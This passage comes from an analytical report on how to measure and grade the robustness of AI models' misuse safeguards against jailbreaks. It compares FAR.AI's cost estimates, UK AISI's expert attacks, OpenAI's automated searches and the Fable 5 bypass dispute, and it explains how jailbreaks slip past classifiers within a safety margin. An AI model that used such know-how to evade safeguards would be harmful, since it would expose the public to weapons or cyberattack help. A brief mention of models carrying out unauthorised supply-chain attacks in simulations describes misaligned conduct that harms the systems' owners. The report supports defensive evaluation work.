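FAR.AI calculated the averages of $58 and $278 by dividing what it spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak but must check that it works reliably. A searcher is also less likely to find any jailbreak if ten of them are slight variations on one idea than if the ten are unrelated.

Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what an attacker would spend to find and confirm a single jailbreak:

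cost = *c* × *m* × (*N* / *S*) × *r*

Here *c* is the average price of a query, *m* is the average number of queries spent on each combination, and *N* is the number of combinations. *S* is the number of combinations expected to pass both a quick screen and a full test, and *r* corrects for near-duplicates. The screen takes 8 queries. The full test takes 103, which is enough to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% fairly reliably.

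Excluding biology, this estimate ranges by domain from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, the estimate is $206, while the simple average in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is $24. Both figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so neither is the full cost for someone starting from nothing.

If no combination works, *S* is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. FAR.AI instead sets *S* to about 3, applying the rule of thumb for failure-free tests to attacks. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 work, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average. FAR.AI's lower bound for the two strong models is $14,200, which would be about $43 for each of the 333 combinations.

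This bound depends on how long FAR.AI searched. If it had tried 10,000 random combinations against Claude Fable 5 and all had failed, the bound would have been about ten times higher for the same safeguards. With a bound of $14,200, the true cost could be $20,000 or $20 million, or the 100 million combinations may contain no universal jailbreak.

The bound also applies only to the average cost, so Timm and colleagues' statement that an attacker "will have to spend at least $14.2k" is too strong. If 3 in 1,000 combinations work, an attacker has a 26% chance of finding a working one among the first 100 tried, for less than a third of that amount.

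FAR.AI's headline claim is that the cost of breaking these models varies by more than a hundredfold. This compares figures from two different methods, the $58 average for Grok 4.5 and the $14,200 from the formula. Using the formula for both, the gap is at least 139-fold in chemistry and at least 69-fold in the cyber domain. Grok 4.5 is still far easier to break, and the models ranked in the same order when FAR.AI varied the formula's assumptions.

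### Robust against whom?

All of FAR.AI's attacks were *static*, meaning they did not change in response to the model's answers. Even the expert chose the 500 combinations in advance. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that search against a live model and plan to cover them in later versions. They excluded, for example, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which UK AISI introduced in February 2026 as an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

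FAR.AI's and UK AISI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore compatible. UK AISI's experts had inside information and could adapt their attacks after every refusal. By the time FAR.AI published its results, which date from the week of 13 July, OpenAI had also changed the safeguards to try to block the jailbreaks UK AISI reported before launch. We can't tell how much each of these factors contributed to the difference. But the pattern was the same for GPT-5.5, where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak and UK AISI found one in six hours.

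Calling GPT-5.6 Sol "robust" without naming an attacker would therefore be misleading. It looks robust against someone who runs a large collection of known attacks and uses whichever ones work. Before launch, it was not robust against government experts who could see how its classifiers reacted. Many of the attackers a developer should worry about fall between these two. They are skilled and adapt their attacks, but have only an ordinary account. Neither test measures how long such an attacker would need to get past the safeguards.

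FAR.AI's proposed *Minimal Standard for Safeguards* is explicitly meant to test resistance to weak attackers. To meet Version 1.0, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the tested kinds reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Several developers already use defences that achieve this and have described them publicly, so a model that fails the standard can be broken in ways its developer could have prevented. FAR.AI says that passing does not guarantee a model is secure.

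Attackers can also choose which model to attack. Someone who would accept help from any of the four could skip Claude Fable 5 and attack Grok 4.5 for about $58. How much they would gain depends on what Grok 4.5 can do, but strong safeguards on one model protect the public less if a similarly capable model is easy to break.

### OpenAI's attacks on its own models

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The search took more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100 chips or their equivalent (about 80 years on a single chip). OpenAI then measured how many tasks in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, the model would solve for an attacker using the best jailbreak from the search.

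| Test on CyberGym | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, no blocking | 83.6% |
| Best jailbreak, no blocking | 83.0% |
| Best jailbreak, original safeguards | 10.0% |
| Best jailbreak, improved safeguards | 0% |

The jailbreak hardly reduced the model's ability, so the drop from 83.0% to 10.0% is due to the safeguards. This measure is useful because it covers what the attacker gets out of the model over hundreds of steps, not just whether the model refuses. But OpenAI had already studied this jailbreak when it improved the safeguards, so the final 0% is weak evidence of how well they withstand jailbreaks OpenAI hasn't seen.

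UK AISI's experts seem to have achieved more in a few hours than this search did in 80 chip-years, since their jailbreaks appeared to preserve the model's abilities with the safeguards running. The comparison is rough because the two may have attacked different versions of the system. Still, even a large amount of computing apparently substitutes poorly for a few hours of expert work, so a developer that reports only its own automated search may be overestimating the effort a person would need.

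Four private organisations also attacked GPT-5.6 for more than a month from 3 June 2026. Like UK AISI, they could read the monitor's reasoning and see the classifiers' labels. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch, but doesn't say how many jailbreaks they found or how long each took. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether the last jailbreak was much harder to find than the first.

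Some of OpenAI's other figures are failure rates. On a difficult set of test conversations, its monitors caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology examples and 80.6% of the high-risk cyber examples. The lower cyber figure is consistent with UK AISI's success there. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Part of this increase could come from blocking more activity overall, since OpenAI admits that the safeguards get in the way of some harmless users. None of these figures shows what happens when someone studies the monitors and tries to get around them.

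OpenAI released its next main model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two kinds of jailbreak test, both run without the classifiers that protect the public service. One kind uses a fixed set of prompts from AI attackers that OpenAI had instructed to jailbreak its earlier models, so, as OpenAI points out, those models can be expected to do worse. If the cyber tests behind the 91.5% used such prompts, some of Astra's lead comes from how OpenAI chose them. OpenAI took half of the fixed prompts from an attacker it had not used in training Astra. This is a good check that Astra hasn't just learned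 one attacker's habits, but it doesn't remove the older models' disadvantage.

In the other kind of test, AI attackers converse with the model and adapt to its answers. OpenAI allows them *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. This is closer to grading by attacker, because the result is stated for a given amount of effort. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models. On a similar test, GPT-5.6 Sol had done only about as well as GPT-5.5, so any gain in Sol's robustness probably came from the layers around the model.

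UK AISI also published a test of Astra on 28 September 2026. It measures how often the model carries out supply-chain attacks without permission in simulations, so it covers the model's own conduct rather than how hard its misuse safeguards are to break.

### Which results can be compared?

| Model and domain | Attacker | Access | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed earlier system, biology | UK AISI expert | Not stated | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak, using a public vulnerability |
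| Unnamed later system, biology | UK AISI expert | Not stated | More than 7 hours | New universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5, cyber | UK AISI experts | Version supplied by OpenAI | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cyber | UK AISI experts | Inside information | Often hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cyber | OpenAI's automated search | Developer's own | Over 700,000 chip hours | Best jailbreak solved 10% of tasks, then 0% after fixes |
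| GPT-5.6 Sol, five domains | FAR.AI, static attacks | Paid service | 1,500 combinations | No universal jailbreak |
| Claude Fable 5, five domains | FAR.AI, static attacks | Paid service | 1,500 combinations | No universal jailbreak |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, five domains | FAR.AI, static attacks | Paid service | 1,500 combinations; about $278 per random success | 18 random and 231 expert universal jailbreaks |
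| Grok 4.5, five domains | FAR.AI, static attacks | Paid service | 1,500 combinations; about $58 per random success | 63 random and 385 expert universal jailbreaks |
| GPT-6 Astra, cyber | OpenAI's jailbreak tests | Developer's own | Not stated | Refused 91.5% of requests |

The four FAR.AI rows are comparable because the models faced the same attacks and requests and were judged by the same criterion. The two unnamed systems are only roughly comparable, because one expert reused a known vulnerability and the other had to find a new one.

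The 7 hours for the unnamed system and the 6 hours for GPT-5.5 can't be used to rank the two, because they concern different domains and UK AISI usually finds biology the hardest to break. We also can't tell from the rows for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol whether OpenAI's cyber safeguards became harder for experts to defeat. "Often within hours" could mean two hours or twenty, and OpenAI describes the testers' inside information only for GPT-5.6 Sol.

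FAR.AI's dollars and UK AISI's hours measure different resources. The $58 pays for queries by someone who already has a toolkit, while the hours are worked by people who may have spent years acquiring their skills. Astra's 91.5% can't be compared with either figure because it is a share of requests, with no stated amount of effort. An attacker who needs only one working jailbreak would care how long it takes to find a prompt among the other 8.5%, and whether that prompt also works on the next request.

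## Can hours and dollars of effort be turned into a level?

UK AISI reports hours and FAR.AI reports dollars, so a scale based on effort needs a way to combine the two. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) proposed a common framework that describes security by how much effort an attacker spends before a breach, just as engineers describe reliability by how long a system runs before it fails.

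### Effort in place of time

Time is a poor measure of how severely attackers have tested a system. A system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, and an attacker can prepare on a machine the owner never sees. A bribe takes almost no time, but a larger one is more likely to work. Littlewood and colleagues therefore use "effort" to cover money, time, experience and ability.

If *E* is the effort needed for the next breach, the chance that the system survives an effort of *e* is

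*R*(*e*) = P(*E* > *e*).

The *hazard rate* is the chance of a breach per unit of further effort, given that there has been none so far. If it has a constant value *λ*, then *R*(*e*) = exp(−*λe*) and the average effort to breach is 1/*λ*. *λ* alone then describes the system's security, and a hundred attackers who spend an hour each are together as likely to breach it as one who spends a hundred hours.

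The rate may not be constant. It may fall as attackers run out of good ideas, since they usually try their best ones first, or rise as they learn about the system from their failures. Littlewood and colleagues thought the two effects might roughly cancel, but said only experiments could settle this.

Researchers in Sweden ran such experiments, starting with a pilot described in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993). For *Security intrusion process* (1997), they invited undergraduates to attack a network of computers and continuously recorded what the students did. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) divides the intrusion process into three phases. In the learning phase, breaches are rare and mostly due to luck. In the standard attack phase, students use known methods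 and succeed much more often. In the innovative attack phase, they have used up the known methods and must invent new ones, so success becomes rarer again.

During the standard phase, the times between breaches fitted an exponential distribution, which is what a constant hazard rate produces. This supports the comparison with reliability, but only while attackers still have known methods to try. FAR.AI's static attacks resemble the standard phase. When UK AISI's experts develop new jailbreaks against well-defended models, they are probably closer to the innovative phase, where there is less reason to expect a constant rate.

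### How the Common Criteria score an attack

The Common Criteria, the evaluation standard for IT products, have a more practical method. Evaluators add up points for what an attack requires, and the total is its *attack potential*. The values below come from Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). This edition replaced version 3.1 for most new evaluations after June 2024, according to atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024).

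| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for a fortnight, 4 for a month, 7 for two months, 10 for three, 13 for four, 15 for five, 17 for six, 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
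| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 |

*Elapsed time* covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. *Expertise* means general skill, such as familiarity with a type of software, while *knowledge of the product* means information about its particular design. That knowledge is classed as restricted if the developer shares it with other organisations under a confidentiality agreement, sensitive if only certain teams inside the company have it, and critical if only a few individuals do.

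The *window of opportunity* reflects how much access to the product the attacker needs, and how many samples of it. Access is "easy" if the attack takes less than a day of access and fewer than ten samples, "moderate" if it takes less than a month and fewer than a hundred, and "difficult" if it exceeds either of those limits. It is "unlimited" if the attacker runs no risk of detection and can get enough samples without trouble. *Equipment* ranges from free downloads to custom-built tools.

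The total determines the band:

| Total | Attack potential required | Strongest attacker the product resists |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None on the scale |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic |
| 20–24 | High | Moderate |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | High |

To test a product, evaluators list possible attacks, score each one and try those whose success is in doubt. One successful attack within the claimed band fails the product. If a developer claims resistance to High attack potential and an attack worth 21 points works, the product resists only Moderate attack potential.

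A product can pass with known weaknesses if exploiting them would take more than the claimed attacker has. *Scheme Note 22* (2022), from the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security, explains that evaluators don't have to test those weaknesses. A pass therefore means that the evaluators found no successful attack within the claimed attacker's means. It doesn't show the minimum effort a successful attack would take.

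The methodology includes an example with a numerical passcode. The passcode must be four different digits that are not in sequence, which leaves 5,026 possible codes. An attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average, which takes about 42 hours because the terminal allows about 60 guesses an hour. A layman could do this with no special equipment, and the attack scores 1 point. The calculation works because the evaluator knows how many codes there are and how fast anyone can try them. Nobody knows how many jailbreaks a model has, so the time needed to defeat an AI safeguard has to be measured by having people search for them.

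### Scoring the GPT-5.5 jailbreak

UK AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 can serve as an illustration. The score below is not an official rating, and the Common Criteria did not design their table for language models. It rests on these assumptions:

- **Elapsed time: 0.** The whole attack took six hours from start to finish. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives this as the time needed to develop the jailbreak.
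- **Expertise: 6.** Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes the testers as expert red-teamers. Several people would still score 6 unless the attack needed experts from clearly different fields.
- **Knowledge: 0.** The testers used only public information about the safeguards.
- **Window of opportunity: 1.** An account counts as a sample, and the attack needs fewer than ten.
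- **Equipment: 0.** An ordinary computer and freely available software are enough.

The total is 7, which is in the Basic band, so the tested version would fail even the lowest level.

Some of these assumptions are doubtful. OpenAI gave UK AISI a lot of inside information about GPT-5.6 Sol, and may have done the same for GPT-5.5. An outsider might also have to work around protections that didn't hinder the testers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is out with expanded cybersecurity safeguards* (2026) mentions monitoring, authenticated access and measures against repeated misuse. The next table varies the assumptions, with invented times for the outsider.

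| Scenario | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total and band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7, Basic |
| Testers used restricted information | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 10, Enhanced-Basic |
| Testers used sensitive information | 0 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 14, Moderate |
| Outsider needs three weeks and can easily replace accounts | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10, Enhanced-Basic |
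| Outsider needs three weeks and account closures limit access | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 14, Moderate |
| Outsider needs three months and can easily replace accounts | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16, Moderate |
| Outsider needs three months and account closures limit access | 10 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 26, Beyond High |
| Layman uses a published jailbreak | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, Basic |

The same jailbreak can therefore fall anywhere from the bottom of the scale to the top band. For a three-month search, the largest uncertainty is whether OpenAI can keep a banned attacker from returning, which makes a difference of 10 points. UK AISI's six hours provide no evidence on this question.

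It would be a mistake to add points for both the inside information and the months an outsider would need without it, because an attacker who could take either route would choose the easier one. Under the Common Criteria, one factor can replace another, and the rating uses the combination with the lower total.

Even with the right assumptions, the table is too coarse for most published AI results. UK AISI's 10-minute and 7-hour jailbreaks would both score 0 for time. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, which would also both score 0.

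The Common Criteria allow other values, stating that theirs are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology. *Experimental vulnerability analysis of QKD based on attack ratings* (2020) applies the table to a way of sharing encryption keys using quantum physics. It drops elapsed time and scores only the other four factors. An AI version would probably need to keep elapsed time and add more divisions below one day.

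Adding the factors together also hides differences that matter to a defender. A layman who needs three months of unlimited access scores 10, the same as an expert who needs an afternoon, restricted information and easy access. The layman leaves three months of suspicious conversations for a monitor to find, but the expert might finish before anyone looks. *Adversary Models for Mobile Device Authentication* (Mayrhofer, Mohan and Sigg, 2020) avoids this by grading capability and effort separately. Its capability scale runs from an ordinary user to someone with the manufacturer's knowledge and access, and its effort scale runs from an individual's resources to a nation state's. Two grades are less convenient than one number, but they would distinguish the layman from the expert.

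### Burglars and bounties

The European standard EN 1627 grades doors and windows by how many minutes they resist a burglar with a given set of tools. A door in resistance class 2 should hold for three minutes against simple tools such as a screwdriver, pliers and wedges. In class 3, the burglar also has a crowbar, and the door should hold for five minutes. Testers check the rating by attacking a sample.

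This is easier to interpret than an attack-potential score, since a buyer can picture the burglar and nobody has to assign points to the tools. An AI grade could similarly specify a public jailbreaking toolkit and 40 hours of work. But a few minutes' resistance is useful mainly because a neighbour may hear the noise. Forty hours would likewise be more useful if the developer noticed the attempts and acted on them within that time. Unlike a burglar, who has to force each new door from the start, someone with a universal jailbreak can reuse it.

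Another measure is the price at which someone will sell a working break. Methods of breaking into phones and computers have long been bought and sold. In 2019, the broker Zerodium offered up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without any action by its owner. Price is an attractive measure because it already combines the seller's time, skill and luck. It also shows how much money an unskilled attacker would need, if the seller is willing to deal with them.

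AI developers' bounties are much smaller. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of their safeguards against biological misuse. If somebody claims such a reward, at least one person could do the work and thought the money was worth it. If nobody does, the jailbreak may be very hard to find, or the few people able to find it may have had better-paid work. The developer sets the reward, so it is not an estimate of what finding a jailbreak costs. A developer could learn more by raising an unclaimed reward in steps until someone came forward, although some researchers might then wait for a higher offer.

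Littlewood and colleagues list curiosity, revenge and personal satisfaction as reasons besides money for attacking systems. Some people might therefore hand over a jailbreak for much less than they spent finding it. Littlewood and colleagues add that even failed attempts can have value. Someone who has ruled out half of all possible passwords knows something another attacker would pay for. A market price for finished jailbreaks would not reflect this trade in partial knowledge.

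### Few testers and unfinished searches

One search gives very little information about the average search time, even if the hazard rate is constant. If a single expert finds a jailbreak in six hours, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 1.6 to 237 hours. Ten independent searches that averaged six hours would narrow it to between 3.5 and 12.5 hours. Few organisations have ten experts to spare for one model, and searches by experts who share an office and swap ideas are not independent.

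The average can also mislead. Suppose half of all testers think in a way that suits the model's weakness and need 2 hours on average, while the other half need 1,000. The average across all testers is 501 hours, but half of them succeed within about ten. A tester who has already failed for 20 hours is almost certainly in the slow half and has about a 2% chance of success in the next 20 hours, while a new tester has about a 51% chance in the same time. A developer who hired one person for a long search could easily conclude that the safeguards were strong, even though five people working for a few days each would probably have broken them. For a misuse threshold, it would be better to report how much effort is enough for, say, 5% of attackers to succeed.

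Many searches end because money or time runs out. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) account for this in *Helpful to a Fault* by using methods from survival analysis, the statistics of how long patients live or machines run. Their automated attacker tries up to ten strategies for each harmful task, with up to ten turns per strategy, and stops when one works. If none works, they record only that all ten failed. They plot the results as a *discovery curve*, the share of tasks on which the attacker has found a jailbreak after each strategy.

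They summarise the curve by adding up its height after each strategy. In an invented example, an attacker has ten strategies to try and eventually succeeds on 60% of tasks against each of two models. If all the successes against the first model come at the first strategy, its total is 10 × 0.6 = 6. If all the successes against the second come at the tenth, its total is 0.6. The attack success rate is the same for both models, although the second took far more effort to break.

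The result still depends on when the test stops. On a scale of how much of a harmful task the AI completes, the open model Qwen3-Next scored 35.1 with a single request, 67.8 when the attacker could try five strategies and 72.7 with ten. We can't tell from these scores what fifty strategies would have achieved, so the attacker's budget has to be reported with the result.

Some certification schemes already fix the evaluation budget in advance. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) describes a European standard, EN 17640, which defines the evaluators' skill levels and estimates the work for each task. This makes evaluations easier to plan and compare, but a developer can't claim that a product withstood more work than the evaluators put in.

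Patching creates a different problem, because the safeguards may change before anyone publishes the result. Once OpenAI had updated GPT-5.5's safeguards, the six-hour figure applied only to an earlier version. The next search could take six minutes if a slight variation still worked, or six weeks if the fix removed the underlying weakness. Developers should fix what testers find, but they shouldn't apply the old figure to the new version or assume that the fix made it stronger.

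Researchers who tried to calculate effort for ordinary computer systems met some of the same difficulties. In a set of slides, researchers at LAAS, a French laboratory, compare two versions of a "mean effort to failure", each assuming an extreme kind of attacker behaviour. They ask how a real attacker would behave, note that the model's weights are arbitrary and conclude that they need real data.

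### What a developer could defensibly claim

Given these limits, a developer should state the test the safeguards passed and avoid converting one search time into a grade. A defensible claim might look like this invented one:

> In September, eight testers with at least three years' experience of jailbreaking each spent 80 hours attacking version 3 of the model. They had no inside information and could each open up to 20 ordinary paid accounts. None found a method that gave usable help with more than half of 50 cyber requests they had not seen before. This claim expires on 31 December, or earlier if the model or its safeguards change or someone publishes a jailbreak that meets the criterion.

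The claim specifies the attacker, the budget, the access, the criterion for success and an expiry date. If any of these were missing, readers could assume whatever suited them. Without the limit of 20 accounts, for instance, they couldn't tell whether the testers failed because the model withstood their attacks or because the developer kept locking them out. Either would be a real protection, but the second would disappear if accounts became easier to buy.

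A scale could then set standard budgets, with one level requiring resistance to 8 hours of such work, the next 80 and the next 800. The steps would be coarse, but a tester could check them, unlike the "moderate" and "extended" resources of IEC 62443. The level would still need a separate entry for each domain, since the same model's resistance can differ so much between biology and hacking.

In the example, eight testers failing for 80 hours each is weaker evidence than the total of 640 hours might suggest. If all eight fail, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 31% of similar people would succeed within 80 hours. To bring that figure below 5%, 59 testers would all have to fail, over a total of 4,720 hours. This is expensive but not absurd for a company that spends 700,000 chip hours on an automated search. A developer that can't find 59 qualified people should publish the 31%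 figure.

The right expiry date depends on how quickly attackers' knowledge changes. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), which discusses a similar points table for car electronics, finds that the state of expert knowledge can shift the scores for time and expertise by up to 16 points. The three easiest bands in that table are only 14, 6 and 5 points wide, so a newly published technique could change a rating without any change to the car. The Swedish certification body asks for a new search of public vulnerability databases if the last one was done 30 days or more before the final report. A developer could similarly search public sources for jailbreaks each month and withdraw the claim early if it found one that worked.

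## How should the seriousness of a single jailbreak be rated?

Developers and governments have to decide how to respond to smaller jailbreaks even if nobody has found a universal one. In June 2026, a report of a smaller jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls on Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. AI Central's *Investor and Informant*, a commentary on the affair, calls this the first export control directed at a specific AI model. Anthropic, which developed the model, and later an industry body responded with draft scales for rating individual jailbreaks.

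### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, through the Project Glasswing programme.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to AI Central, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about it on the evening of 11 June. The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm the next day. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

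The order cited national security but gave no specific details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. In a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had come forward with a jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or remove the model. "Dario refused," Sacks wrote. He thought calling the jailbreak minor was inconsistent with Anthropic's identity as a safety company.

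Anthropic replied on 12 June that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which the company said other public models could find without a bypass. It argued that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak like this, new releases across the industry would essentially stop.

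Anthropic's account of 30 June added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. By then Anthropic had tried the same problems on weaker models. Several, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but might not stop variations as reliably.

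Press accounts support this sequence of events but add little evidence about how serious the jailbreak was. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* repeats Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. Tom's Hardware reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted, but Anthropic is the public source for the view that they are "extraordinarily strong".

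It is also unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative or at the government's request. IBTimes UK cites a source who said that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat. This seems inconsistent with Sacks's account that Amodei refused a request, but both could be true if the request and the deadline came within hours of each other.

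### Two thresholds that nobody had agreed

By the end of June, both sides accepted that Amazon had bypassed a safeguard. Jassy had told officials that the model produced information useful for cyberattacks, while Anthropic described the same output as routine defensive work. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a list of a program's flaws helps the owner fix them and an intruder exploit them.

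They disagreed about whether this bypass was intolerable, and they had not agreed before the release on a threshold that could settle the question. Anthropic had aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to find, and had said at launch that some narrow ones would turn up. Testers inside and outside the company, including UK AISI and the US government, had spent thousands of hours in total on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. By Anthropic's standard, Amazon's finding was expected. Sacks's post implies a much stricter standard, under which the developer must either fix a jailbreak found by a credible tester or withdraw the model.

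Neither standard is precise enough to settle a dispute. Anthropic's leaves open how many tasks a narrow jailbreak may cover and how much money counts as "very expensive". Sacks's doesn't distinguish a jailbreak that reveals a known bug from one that helps someone shut down a power grid. Officials could have checked the report against a published claim like the invented one about eight testers. A method that unlocked one kind of behaviour, whoever found it, would not have contradicted a claim about half of 50 different cyber requests.

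Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence about the answers in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about the technique. If a codebase contains only easy flaws, strong and weak models will find the same ones. We would also want to know what Fable 5 would find if someone used the technique on code with flaws that no other model can detect. Anthropic may well be right that the technique exposed no capability unique to its strongest models, but the comparison it published covers the vulnerabilities that Amazon happened to report.

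### Bypassing the safety margin

Anthropic's explanation of why the bypass was minor depends on how it sets its classifiers. In a post after the relaunch, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into systems to test them, developing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to users it knows to be legitimate |
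| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

A request to test the kind of safety controller that TRITON attacked belongs to the high-risk group, even if it comes from the engineer responsible for the plant.

The *safety margin* is the set of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones get through. Suppose a classifier gives a request to build a chain of exploits a score of 0.9 out of 1 and a routine check for vulnerabilities 0.3, and a jailbreak lowers any score by 0.3. With a cutoff of 0.7, the exploit request drops to 0.6 and gets through. With a cutoff of 0.2, the classifier still blocks the exploit request, but the routine check drops to 0 and gets through. Someone could then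 truthfully report a jailbreak of the stricter system, even though it still blocks the dangerous request.

Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much larger than in any previous launch, and it thinks that all the jailbreaks reported by 30 June reached only this margin or a minor grey area beyond it. This is plausible for the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but less so for the exploit code, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. A much smaller model could write the same code, which is a good reason to think it did little harm, but the task the classifier let through was still exploit development.

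A wide margin also makes bypass counts misleading. A developer who blocks more harmless requests gives people more blocks to get past, so jailbreak reports could increase while harmful help becomes harder to obtain. If governments reacted to every bypass, developers would have a reason to make their safeguards less cautious.

The margin inconveniences ordinary users, and the new classifier made this worse by flagging more harmless coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, the service passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's tests showed could also find the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. If those tests are right, the fix did little to hinder attackers and mostly burdened programmers.

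### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in the same post. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Nothing new | Work at the level of an expert, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
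| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

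Capability gain depends on how much hacking knowledge the model supplies, while ease of weaponisation depends on how much the user needs to know about language models. A jailbreak could produce excellent exploits but work only for someone with years of prompting experience.

The sum of the four scores determines which of five bands the jailbreak falls into: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each band should be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

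Reviewers can raise the calculated band but never lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is possible soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with others. The rule is sensible because a developer usually has more reason to argue a rating down than up. But it applies only after somebody has scored the axes, and a developer who wants a low rating could already have scored them leniently.

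Adding the scores is easier to defend than the multiplication that Braband criticised in the IEC draft, because Anthropic intends the scale to be roughly logarithmic. Finding out whether a step in discoverability matters as much as a step in capability gain would take data on actual attacks.

Discoverability also depends partly on what people do after the discovery. A technique scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it secret, but the score would have to rise if the reporter's notes leaked or a second person found the same method. A low discoverability score is therefore a poor reason to postpone a fix.

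Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, the month it became public, would have been severe because no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would provide no capability gain today and be rated CJS-0, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

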